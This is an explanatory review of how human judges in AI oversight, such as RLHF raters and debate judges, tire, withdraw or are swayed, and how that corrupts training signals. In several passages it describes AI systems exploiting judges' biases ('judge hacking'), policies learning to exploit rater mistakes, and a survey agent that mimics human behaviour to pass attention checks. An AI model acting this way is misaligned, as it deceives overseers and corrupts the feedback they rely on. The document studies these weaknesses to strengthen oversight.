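# Judge fatigue, withdrawal and hostility in human oversight of AI

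## What does a human judge do in AI oversight, and how can the judge fail?

Developers train and check many AI systems partly by asking people whether an output is good, or which of two outputs is better. Here, a judge is anyone whose verdict on an AI output or a debate helps train or check a system. A rater is a judge who labels or compares many short items, usually for pay. Training on these verdicts shapes how the system behaves even in cases no person ever sees.

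The judge's work gets harder as AI systems get better. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of a judge who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they could not check unaided. These methods still rely on a human verdict at some point, and people get tired, stop trying, or come to dislike the way someone argues.

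### How human verdicts enter training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helped to shape the language models behind today's chatbots. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives a simpler example, a simulated robot that should do a backflip. Nobody can demonstrate the right movement of every joint, but a rater can watch two clips and say which looks more like a backflip. The developer uses many such choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, which scores any clip by how much people would probably like it. The robot's controller, or policy, then practises by trial and error, and training strengthens whatever scores well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that training the reward model separately lets the policy learn from attempts that nobody has labelled. The raters'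 mistakes also affect how those attempts are scored, and the survey notes the concern that a policy may learn to exploit those mistakes.

In debate, two AI systems compete to answer a question. Each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person then reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. That debater wins and the other loses. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

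A debate follows one line of argument of the many possible, and when the players are strong, that line is evidence about the rest. This keeps the transcript short, but a judge who skims past the remark about expedited passports gets the whole question wrong. Since people cannot judge every debate in a long training run, Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model to predict their verdicts, so a judge's lapse can also spread through the reward model.

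*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as the comparison condition for debate. In consultancy, a single expert argues for a single answer, which is wrong half the time, while the judge asks questions. A consultant told to argue for Bali would not mention the passport, and there is no Alice to bring it up. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) observes that the judge cannot easily tell an honest consultant, who has no contrary evidence to show, from a dishonest one who is hiding it.

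When Michael and colleagues had human experts argue about a text hidden from the judge, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When AI systems replaced the experts, the figures were 78% and 80%, at least partly because those systems argued badly for wrong answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much newer model to argue about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life and exascale computing. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so people still chose the false statement more than four times in ten. Under consultancy, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

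Recursive reward modelling trains AI assistants on easier judgements so that they can help people make harder ones. Suppose a system writes hundred-page reports on the effects of quantitative easing. No rater can check one properly in an afternoon. But raters can compare two summaries of a single chapter, or say whether a cited table supports the sentence that cites it, and those judgements can train one assistant to summarise and another to check citations. A person then uses both assistants to decide which of two reports is better, and that decision trains the system that writes the reports. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that neither this method nor debate has a good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

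### Fatigue, withdrawal and hostility

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) could not rule out that this judging would need tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions. Some judges will lapse over that much repetitive work, and an observer can detect several kinds of lapse without relying on the judges' own reports.

Fatigue is a decline in the quality of judgement caused by time spent on the task. To measure it, an experimenter needs items with known answers, placed at random through the session so that the late ones are no harder than the early ones. If accuracy falls as the session goes on, that indicates fatigue. But judges may also improve with practice as they tire, so steady accuracy does not prove that they stayed fresh.

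Withdrawal means putting in less effort than the task needs. It ranges from skimming to quitting, and includes pasting the item into a chatbot and submitting its answer. Reading time and early stopping reveal much of it. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of 100 words to keep human judges' attention, so a full transcript could run to 600 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need two and a half minutes to read that, so a judge who gives a verdict after twenty seconds has not read the whole debate.

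A less visible form of withdrawal is satisficing, which means settling for a good enough answer instead of working out the best one. In the workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues count it among the distortions in the human feedback used to build production AI systems. Judges can withdraw without being tired, as when a rater paid by the item skims from the start. A tired but conscientious judge may instead keep reading every word while taking in less and less.

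Hostility is antagonism in the exchange, either in the tone of an argument or in the judge's feelings towards a debater, the AI or the task. The cleanest way to test the effect of a hostile tone is to change only the tone. Two groups of judges read the same debate, with the same facts in the same order, but in one version one debater sneers at the other. If the verdicts differ by more than chance, the sneering caused the difference, since the evidence was the same. Irving and Askell wondered whether people judge calm debates better than emotional ones, and allowed that the reverse might be true. Paying attention to tone can be reasonable, since UK AISI notes that non-experts can use tone, confidence and crispness to judge how far to trust an expert.

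Fresh, attentive judges also make mistakes. The reasons Irving and Askell give include bias, missing knowledge of the subject, and questions that need more thinking than a person can do in the time. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues study the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Errors of this sort are present from the first item, and although a break should restore a tired judge, it will not correct them.

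Researchers already separate these causes, at least in principle. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list limited attention, biased judgement and limited expertise as distinct bottlenecks in human supervision. Khan and colleagues reviewed each of their judges' wrong verdicts and counted cases where the judge misread or overlooked key evidence separately from cases where the judge failed to get it from a consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a formal model, with one rate for how often a check passes a false claim and another for how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

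In a working judge, the causes probably mix. Irving and Askell expect direct answers to reflect mostly fast, heuristic judgement, but they want to capture slow deliberation as well. Someone who is exhausted or has stopped trying presumably deliberates even less, so biases that effort would have restrained may show more strongly. This is a conjecture, but it matters because, if it is right, lapses would push verdicts in a particular direction.

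### Random and systematic error

Averaging many judgements shrinks random errors but not systematic ones, which lean in one direction. In a made-up example, judges choose correctly between two answers 80% of the time when they read properly, and they stop reading on half the items. If they guess at random on those items, their accuracy falls to 65%, but a majority vote among 101 judges who lapse independently still finds the right answer more than 99% of the time. If they instead pick the longer answer whenever they stop reading, their accuracy falls to 40% on questions where the longer answer is wrong. The majority is then right on only about one in fifty of those questions, and adding judges lowers that rate further.

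*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the AI Security Institute, describes a similar requirement for debate. A protocol can overcome noise in human answers by sampling enough of them, but where people are systematically wrong, it has to find different questions to ask. Irving and colleagues had earlier said that in ordinary supervised learning, a model fitted to human answers can go beyond its training data only by removing unsystematic errors. Random error still makes each verdict less informative, so training needs more verdicts, and in a debate with only one judge there are no other verdicts to average out the error.

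Training also makes a systematic error worse than its frequency suggests, because it rewards the system for whatever the judge favours. If withdrawn raters favour long answers, the system learns to write longer ones, and more of its output is then of the kind those raters judge unreliably. Carro and colleagues call it judge hacking when an AI system exploits judges' prior beliefs, intuitions and biases. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that AI systems that do research have the same problem, because optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

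The same fall in accuracy can come from different kinds of error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a collection of solutions in which experts have marked the errors, describes two possibilities as debate questions get harder. Judges might struggle more without making errors that reward dishonesty. Or debaters on both sides might increasingly argue for dubious claims, because being right gives them less of an advantage. The training signal would be only weak in the first case but harmful in the second.

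A UK AISI research agenda lists limited attention among the reasons people could introduce systematic error into a training signal, along with idiosyncratic priors, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. It offers no measurements to support the list. Whether inattention causes systematic error depends on what judges do instead of reading. Guessing at random adds noise, but judges who rely on an argument's length, its confidence or their first impression are biased in ways a debater can exploit.

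### Debate as an amplifier of the judge

Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that debate magnifies the qualities a judge brings to it. A strong enough judge can follow an argument they could never have devised, and can test it for consistency and against facts they can check. A biased judge who is willing to adjust may drop the bias once a debater exposes it. If a judge can check facts but doesn't know where to look, an honest debater can show them. The verdict is then better than the judge's unaided opinion, and the debaters learn that honest arguments win.

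A weak judge who enjoys hearing their prejudices confirmed rewards debaters for confirming them. One with a strong confirmation bias may accept misleading evidence and then refuse to hear why it misleads. The best strategy against such judges can be a convincing falsehood rather than the truth, and training will tend to find it. If this picture is right, debate works only with judges above some level of ability.

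Irving and Askell call the threshold model only an intuition. The region between success and failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. They also don't claim to know whether people are above or below the threshold.

The results of Carro and colleagues partly fit the idea of a threshold in judging skill. With AI models as judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.85% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Yet human judges improved, even though their starting accuracy was lower than either model's. Starting accuracy mostly reflects what a judge already knew about the topic, whereas the threshold concerns skill at weighing arguments, which the experiment did not measure separately.

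If a threshold exists, a judge may cross it. Someone who follows a transcript closely at the start of a session may be skimming by the end, and the debaters would then face a weaker judge. Irving and Askell did not draw this inference, and they do not list tiredness among their reasons why people answer wrongly. The inference is sound only if such a lapse damages the abilities their argument relies on, above all the ability to follow a chain of reasoning and to give up a first impression when somebody refutes it.

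## Do people judge worse as a session goes on?

Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested whether people's judgment declines during a session. The people they studied watched dials, heard parole requests, answered medical calls or labelled images. None of them judged arguments between AI systems, so any conclusion about debate judges is an extrapolation from different tasks. Paid annotation is the most similar task because it has the same pace and repetition as a rater's job.

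### Watching for rare events

In 1943 the British Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. He built a laboratory version of the task, the clock test, in which people watched a hand step round a dial and had to report an occasional double step. Sessions ran for more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people made mistakes. Psychologists call the fall in detection during a watch the vigilance decrement. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, it typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the decline in the first 15.

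A watcher may miss more targets because they have become harder to tell from everything else, which is a loss of sensitivity in signal detection theory. Or the watcher may want more evidence before reporting anything, which is a stricter criterion. Suppose a judge checks 100 answers, ten of them flawed, and flags eight of the flawed answers and nine of the sound ones. An hour later, on 100 similar answers, the judge flags only six of the flawed ones. If the judge still flags nine sound answers, sensitivity has fallen. If the judge now flags only three sound answers, sensitivity is about the same and the criterion is stricter. Because most answers are sound, the stricter criterion raises overall accuracy from 89% to 93%. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the judge had improved, even though the judge now misses four flaws instead of two.

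*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces a long dispute over whether watchers lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. In 1963 one pair of researchers found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while another pair, using a different clock task, reported a loss. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found an average loss of sensitivity of 0.71 on a standardised scale. Critics have since objected that watchers in many such studies raise very few false alarms. Because their false alarms can hardly fall further, a stricter criterion reduces only their detections, which looks like lost sensitivity.

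The difference matters for oversight because a stricter criterion is a systematic error that makes every tired checker more likely to report that nothing is wrong. A rater who must choose between two answers can't report that, so a stricter criterion cannot do the same harm there. Sensitivity can still fall, and the 1963 clock experiments that found a loss of sensitivity also found it in forced-choice tasks.

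Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people miss targets more often when targets are rare. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the late 1960s with a similar result. A row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and people had to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. Between 2% and 36% of rows contained a larger disk, depending on the condition. People caught a larger share of the targets when targets were common, but they also raised more false alarms. As the session went on, they remained just as able to tell targets from non-targets but became a little less willing to report one, especially where targets were rare. If judges behave the same way, they will miss a larger share of an AI system's mistakes when it makes fewer of them, especially late in a session.

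Some features of rating work may protect against the decrement. In the analysis by See and colleagues, when people could compare digits or letters directly, the predicted loss of sensitivity was near zero at the slowest pace and about 0.5 at the fastest. This is mildly encouraging for raters who see two answers on one screen. When people had to compare each symbol with a standard held in memory, as raters do when they score answers one at a time, the average loss was above 0.75 at either pace. But the 0.75 figure comes from only eight conditions, and a "slow" task in this literature can present 15 stimuli a minute, whereas a debate judge may give one verdict in five minutes and can usually reread.

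Klein and Feltmate also raise the possibility that the watcher stops looking for a while, which neither sensitivity nor criterion describes. Someone who daydreams for five minutes reports no targets and raises no false alarms. When results are averaged, this looks much like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Verdicts alone are therefore not a reliable way to tell a tired judge from one who has withdrawn.

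### Long runs of decisions

Judging a debate also means weighing evidence and committing to an answer. Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that making decisions wears people down and so worsens their later decisions. The best-known evidence for it comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli parole judges over 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of prisoners' requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that mentally depleted judges fall back on the status quo by refusing requests. Refusals did seem to take less effort, averaging 5.2 minutes compared with 7.4 for approvals.

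This interpretation requires the order of cases to be unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that the two were related. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and they were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not report whether the decline was as large with that control.

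Glöckner also doubted the size of the effect. A fall from 65% to 5% amounts to 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. He simulated a rational parole judge who never tires but avoids starting a case that would run into the break. With five minutes left, only 12% of the cases that deserve approval would fit, against 46% of those that deserve refusal. The last cases in a session are therefore mostly refusals, and the simulated approval rate falls steeply although the judge's standards never change. Danziger and colleagues had said that parole judges knew nothing about the next case, so Glöckner also simulated a judge without foresight. A decline of roughly 15% still appeared, because the original analysis had dropped the last 5% of cases in each session.

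New data from the same parole setting suggest that the decline is at least partly real. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on the original study, analysed 804 other rulings in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. Approval fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session, and the chance of parole dropped by 1.38 percentage points with each later place in the queue. Of twelve characteristics they checked, only the presence of a lawyer varied with position, and approval still declined when they controlled for it. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that session planning was the main cause. They cannot say whether tiredness, hunger or mood was responsible.

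A higher refusal rate does not by itself show worse judgement, since nobody knows the right answer to a parole request. Meier and colleagues offer indirect evidence on whether judgement got worse. They treat the order of cases as close to random and estimate that early release made prisoners less likely to return to prison. If that is correct, some of the late refusals were mistakes by the parole system's own standard.

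Danziger and colleagues favoured an explanation based on ego depletion, the theory that self-control uses up a limited mental resource. That explanation has held up less well than the pattern itself. Glöckner cites a replication in which 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. He allows that work may exhaust people more than laboratory tasks do, but an effect that small gives no reason to expect approvals to collapse within a couple of hours.

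Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, ran a much cleaner test. Nurses on a Swedish telephone line rate how urgently each caller needs care, and calls reach them in close to random order. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift take calls from the same queue as nurses who have just arrived. The morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, compared with little more than half an hour and about four calls for the new arrivals. A journal accepted the analysis plan before the researchers had access to the new data, which left them little room to search for a pattern afterwards.

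The researchers expected tired nurses to give higher urgency ratings as a precaution, and to more often give the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint. Neither effect was large enough to matter. The odds of a usual rating were 7% higher among the morning nurses, with a plausible range from 6% lower to 20% higher, and their urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher. A comparison of calls before and after breaks showed slight differences in the opposite direction. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if there was no effect as if the predicted effect existed.

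A less careful study could have found decision fatigue in the same nurses' records. The share of calls with the highest urgency rating rose from 14.8% around eight in the morning to 21.1% around midnight, but Andersson and colleagues think the mix of patients probably changes over the day. Such a change could also explain earlier findings that doctors prescribe more antibiotics as a shift goes on, which *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites in support of decision fatigue.

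But Andersson and colleagues did not measure whether the ratings were correct. If a tired nurse made more mistakes in both directions, average urgency would stay the same and the ratings would move away from the nurse's usual choice, which would have been counted in the study as evidence against decision fatigue. The results are therefore better evidence against a systematic shift than against extra random error.

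Financial analysts' earnings forecasts can be checked against actual earnings. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, which covers 23 articles, includes an analysis of 605,835 such forecasts. As analysts issued more forecasts in a day, their accuracy fell and they relied more on rules of thumb. However, if analysts start with the companies they know best, their later forecasts would be worse even without fatigue.

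The field evidence is therefore consistent with a modest effect of long working sessions, which probably differs between jobs, but it doesn't support a general collapse of judgement within hours. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects to using the parole result to argue for automated decision aids in law, because the effect itself is doubtful. The same caution applies to citing it as proof that human oversight of AI fails within hours.

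### Annotation over weeks and months

Annotators' work is closer to that of raters, because they apply the same few labels to hundreds or thousands of short items. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets, and the software recorded the time of every label. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With five labels to choose from, this means two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

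Abdulmumin and colleagues also looked for "autopilot", their term for giving the same label repeatedly without thinking. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training round to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was consistent for two of the students and weaker for the third. The researchers read this as reduced engagement, partly because neither tweet length nor uncertainty about a tweet's language explained the disagreements.

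A change in the mix of tweets can also lengthen runs. Among tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral in the finished dataset, about 43% are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. If tweets in those proportions arrived in random order, a perfectly attentive annotator would produce runs averaging about 1.6 identical labels. If a later batch were 55% neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive, the average would be about 1.8. Late runs would therefore be evidence of autopilot only if they were longer than expected from the mix of tweets in those batches. The starting figure also comes from a training round of only 65 tweets.

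The fall in agreement may also have come from students labelling the same tweet further apart in time, an explanation that Abdulmumin and colleagues give more weight than autopilot. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The students labelled the early batches during normal lectures, largely in step. Later batches ran into tests and deadlines, and in the seventh the labels for a tweet were on average more than 20 days apart. The students could not see one another's labels, but three people who reach the same tweet within a minute, as happened 901 times, may well be sitting together, and talking would also produce near-perfect agreement. If they did talk, the early figures were too high, and part of the apparent decline came from students no longer conferring.

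Three student annotators are too few to show much. If each annotator's runs were equally likely to lengthen or shorten by chance, all three would lengthen one time in eight. The annotators also worked through the batches in the same order, so the study cannot separate the effect of the later batches themselves from the effect of weeks of annotating.

A much larger study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found almost no decline across about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's questions and answers. Among those who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions. On the checking task, agreement with the majority rose slightly, from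 88.1% to 89.0%, while the time per item fell from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. The students in the Setswana study also sped up most between the first two batches while agreement stayed high, so speed alone is weak evidence of carelessness.

These averages compare the beginning and end of each worker's time on the task, which could last months. They would miss a worker who got worse every evening and recovered every morning. Hata and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against a slow decline over weeks, but much weaker evidence about whether workers get worse by the third hour of a session. Workers could also stop whenever they felt tired, and Hata and colleagues suspect that many did.

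Weak workers also tended to leave. In a follow-up experiment, Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a strict or a lenient standard for accepting their work, and showed some of them their scores. Quality was about the same in every group, but of the 267 workers who faced the strict standard and could see their scores, 200 stopped after falling below it. The long-run figures for the main datasets cover only people who stayed for 100 tasks (657 of 2,674 workers for descriptions and 177 of 3,913 for checking). Those figures therefore leave out anyone whose work deteriorated so quickly that they quit before then.

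The freedom to leave could explain much of the difference between the two studies. The Setswana project kept the same three students throughout, including during their deadlines, whereas Mechanical Turk workers could leave after four minutes. Difficulty may also explain some of it. One of Hata and colleagues' checks asked whether "the zebras have stripes" correctly described part of a picture, which a tired worker can still answer. Most disagreements in the Setswana tweets were about whether a remark was negative or merely reported something bad, which depends on irony and context. If fatigue mainly makes people read less carefully, judgments will worsen first on items that need careful reading. Debate transcripts are harder than either task, so steady performance on simple picture checks is weak evidence that debate judges will stay accurate.

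### Isolating fatigue

A change in average accuracy can mislead in either direction. Imagine ten raters, five who are right 90% of the time and five who are right 70% of the time, for an average of 80%. All ten tire and lose five percentage points, and the weaker five quit. The average of the remaining raters is 85%, although every rater got worse. An experimenter should follow each person separately, pay everyone for the full session so that few leave, and compare the early accuracy of those who quit with that of those who stay.

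Practice can hide fatigue in the same way. To separate the two effects, two groups could label the same 400 items, one in a single day and the other at 50 a day for eight days. By the last 50 items, both groups have had the same amount of practice, but only one has been working for hours. Each rater would see the items in a different random order, so the mix of right answers would stay the same from start to finish. Items with known answers would need to include both sound and flawed work, because a stricter criterion and a loss of sensitivity look alike if every test item is flawed.

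Experimenters should show raters some items twice early in the session and other items twice late. The two showings should be close together, but with enough other items between them that the rater doesn't simply remember the first answer. A rater who contradicts themselves more often on the late items is making more random errors, and the experimenter can see this even when nobody knows the correct answers.

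Researchers should record breaks directly. Andersson and colleagues had to infer them from gaps between calls, so they could have counted half an hour of paperwork as rest. Researchers should also randomize when breaks happen, because if raters rest whenever they feel tired, those who work longest without stopping will tend to be the ones who tire least.

Boredom is the hardest cause to separate from fatigue, and researchers disagree about how much each explains the vigilance decrement. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes one family of theories in which monitoring is stressful and demanding. If overload is the problem, switching to an equally demanding task should not help much, so boredom is the likelier cause if accuracy recovers after such a switch without rest.

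Any such experiment also has to be large. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% by the usual statistical standards takes roughly 1,100 known-answer judgements from early in the session and another 1,100 from late in the session, and more if people differ widely in how much they tire. Three annotators who each judged 50 known-answer items early and 50 late would supply only 150 judgements for each period.

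## What do raters do when they stop trying?

A paid rater who stops trying, whether tired or not, may skim, choose by a surface feature such as length, repeat the same answer, click at random, quit, or paste the item into a chatbot. Some of these behaviours are clearly visible in the data, but others can look like careful work.

### Satisficing in a single comparison

The usual explanation is the survey researcher Jon Krosnick's 1991 account of satisficing. To answer a question well, a person has to understand it, recall relevant information, form a judgement, and fit that judgement to the answers on offer. People who satisfice take these steps half-heartedly, or skip recall and judgement altogether. Krosnick expected more satisficing when the task is hard or the person has little ability or motivation. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*,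 suggest that labelling may be even more prone to such problems than surveys are, because it is so repetitive.

A rater might compare two 600-word answers about whether a tenant can withhold rent over a broken boiler. The first has neat headings and a confident tone but omits a local rule that tenants must give written notice before they stop paying. The second is plainer and includes the rule. At 240 words a minute, reading both takes five minutes. A conscientious rater notices the difference, looks up the rule and chooses the second answer. A rater who satisfices mildly reads both, finds the first clearer and chooses it without checking. One who satisfices heavily sees the headings and chooses the first answer within ten seconds.

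All of Krosnick's conditions could apply here. The task is hard because the answers are long and differ in one legal detail. The rater may know nothing about housing law or may read English slowly. Motivation may be low because the rater has already done forty comparisons and never learns what happens to the verdicts. Judging gets harder as AI systems improve, so Krosnick's account implies that raters will satisfice more over time, even if the raters stay the same.

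### Skimming, repetition and random clicks

Reading times give a rough measure of how common skimming is. *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?* (2014) timed people as they read short moral stories and judged them. Most adults read 200 to 340 words a minute, but 54 people, a fifth of the sample, went through two or more stories at over 675 words a minute. The true share of skimmers was probably higher, because that cutoff is about twice the top of the normal range and the recorded time also included choosing an answer.

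Participants in *Conducting Web-Based Experiments for Numerical Cognition Research* (2019) did better. They were recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Two of the 81 spent less than ten seconds on the instructions, and seven answered more than 15% of the trials wrongly. These rates depend on the platform, the task and the cut-off, so they are only a rough guide to what AI raters do.

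The lengthening runs of identical labels in the Setswana tweets may be an example of repeating one answer. A rater comparing two AI outputs can do the same by always choosing the one on the left. This habit adds only random error if the software shuffles the sides, but it makes the newer model look better than it is if the developer always puts that model's output on the left. *Careless responding detection revisited* (2024) found that response patterns can reveal careless answering, and may do so better than bogus questions.

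Random clicking can come from inability as well as laziness. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman found that survey responses that looked automated came from people in other countries who spoke little or no English and wanted the payment. They cannot do the task properly however hard they try, so in Krosnick's terms the main problem is ability.

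### Quitting

Weak workers tended to leave the Mechanical Turk tasks that Hata and colleagues studied, which probably helped keep data quality up. In an experiment, the same tendency can make an effect appear when there is none.

The psychologists Haotian Zhou and Ayelet Fishbach showed in 2016 that dropout can bias a study's results. In standard psychology tasks run online, they found that 30% to 50% of participants quit before the end. They also deliberately produced the absurd result that imagining putting on eyeliner makes people lose weight. Men were more likely to quit the eyeliner task, so the group that finished it had a higher share of women and weighed less on average.

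The same thing could happen in a test of debate. Suppose 100 people judge debates and another 100 judge consultancies. In each group, half are careful and reach the right verdict 80% of the time, and half are hurried and reach it 60% of the time. Neither protocol improves anyone's accuracy. All the consultancy judges finish, and they get 70% of verdicts right. Debate transcripts are longer, and 40 of the 50 hurried judges quit. The 60 who remain get 46 verdicts right, or 77%, so debate appears to raise accuracy by seven percentage points.

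Counting everyone who quit as wrong would overcorrect, bringing the result to 46%. Researchers should at least report how many people started and finished each condition. Equal dropout rates are reassuring but not conclusive, because careful people may leave one group while hurried people leave the other.

### Handing the task to an AI

Language models let crowdworkers withdraw and still submit fluent work. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% had used a language model, although the sample contained fewer than fifty people. The same group later found that up to 24% still used one after being asked not to, as Rilla, Werner and colleagues report in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026).

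Rilla and colleagues distinguish partial help, such as having a chatbot polish an answer, from delegating the whole task to an AI agent. In their pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some of this was probably innocent, since a participant might copy the instructions into a translator. But the answers also included phrases such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

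Raters who compare two outputs don't have to write anything, so using a chatbot saves them less effort than it would if they were writing a summary. It can still save them, say, five minutes of reading.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that completes surveys on its own. For each survey, he gave it an invented age, education, income and political party, along with a memory of its earlier answers. It imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. The agent took 20 standard attention checks 300 times each and failed only 10 of the 6,000 attempts. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that few people can do, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, where success would have shown that it wasn't human. A developer who trusted such checks would have accepted the agent's labels as careful human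 work.

This shows that an agent can pass as a person, but not how many agents are doing so. Critics, including a Prolific employee, objected in a letter posted by ResearchDMR that passing an isolated check is much easier than going undetected on a platform that tracks identities, devices and behaviour across many surveys. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the detection tool in a study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as coming from agents, but about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth.

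The most careful estimate so far of how often AI agents answer online surveys comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave tests for detecting AI agents to 211 people in person, to learn how often real humans fail, and kept the five that worked best. Only 2.4% of these people failed any of the five, whereas every commercial AI agent given simple instructions failed at least one. On Prolific, 6% of participants failed, which was not reliably different from the in-person rate. The failure rate was between 9% and 20% for five other sources and 41% for Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

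An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that passed those it tried. But the agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that many agents went undetected. Their count is also uncertain because a person who pastes in an answer can fail the tests, and one who gets a little help from a chatbot can pass.

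Delegated answers can shift a survey's average. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Participants who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. The Mechanical Turk sample initially seemed much more tolerant of the practice than people tested in person, but after the researchers removed participants who failed, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Preference data could go wrong in the same way, by recording a chatbot's choices as human ones. None of these studies measured raters who work for an AI developer, so they don't show how much existing preference data is affected.

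### Carelessness or no settled view

A rater who contradicts an earlier rating may have been careless, or may never have had a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that much preference data has the second problem. A non-attitude is their term for an answer from someone who has no opinion. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording.

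Ghafouri and colleagues looked first at PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. In 44 cases, the same person had scored an identical response to an identical prompt twice, with a difference of at least 15 points out of 100. One rater scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view. In one of the cases attributed to confusion or inattention, the chatbot had repeated the user's message, and the rater scored it 47 once and 1 the other time. The researchers selected cases with large differences, so these figures do not show how often raters contradict themselves.

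Their other dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people on Prolific rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The 16.7% figure gives some idea of how often surface wording sways a rating, but it rests on only three pairs.

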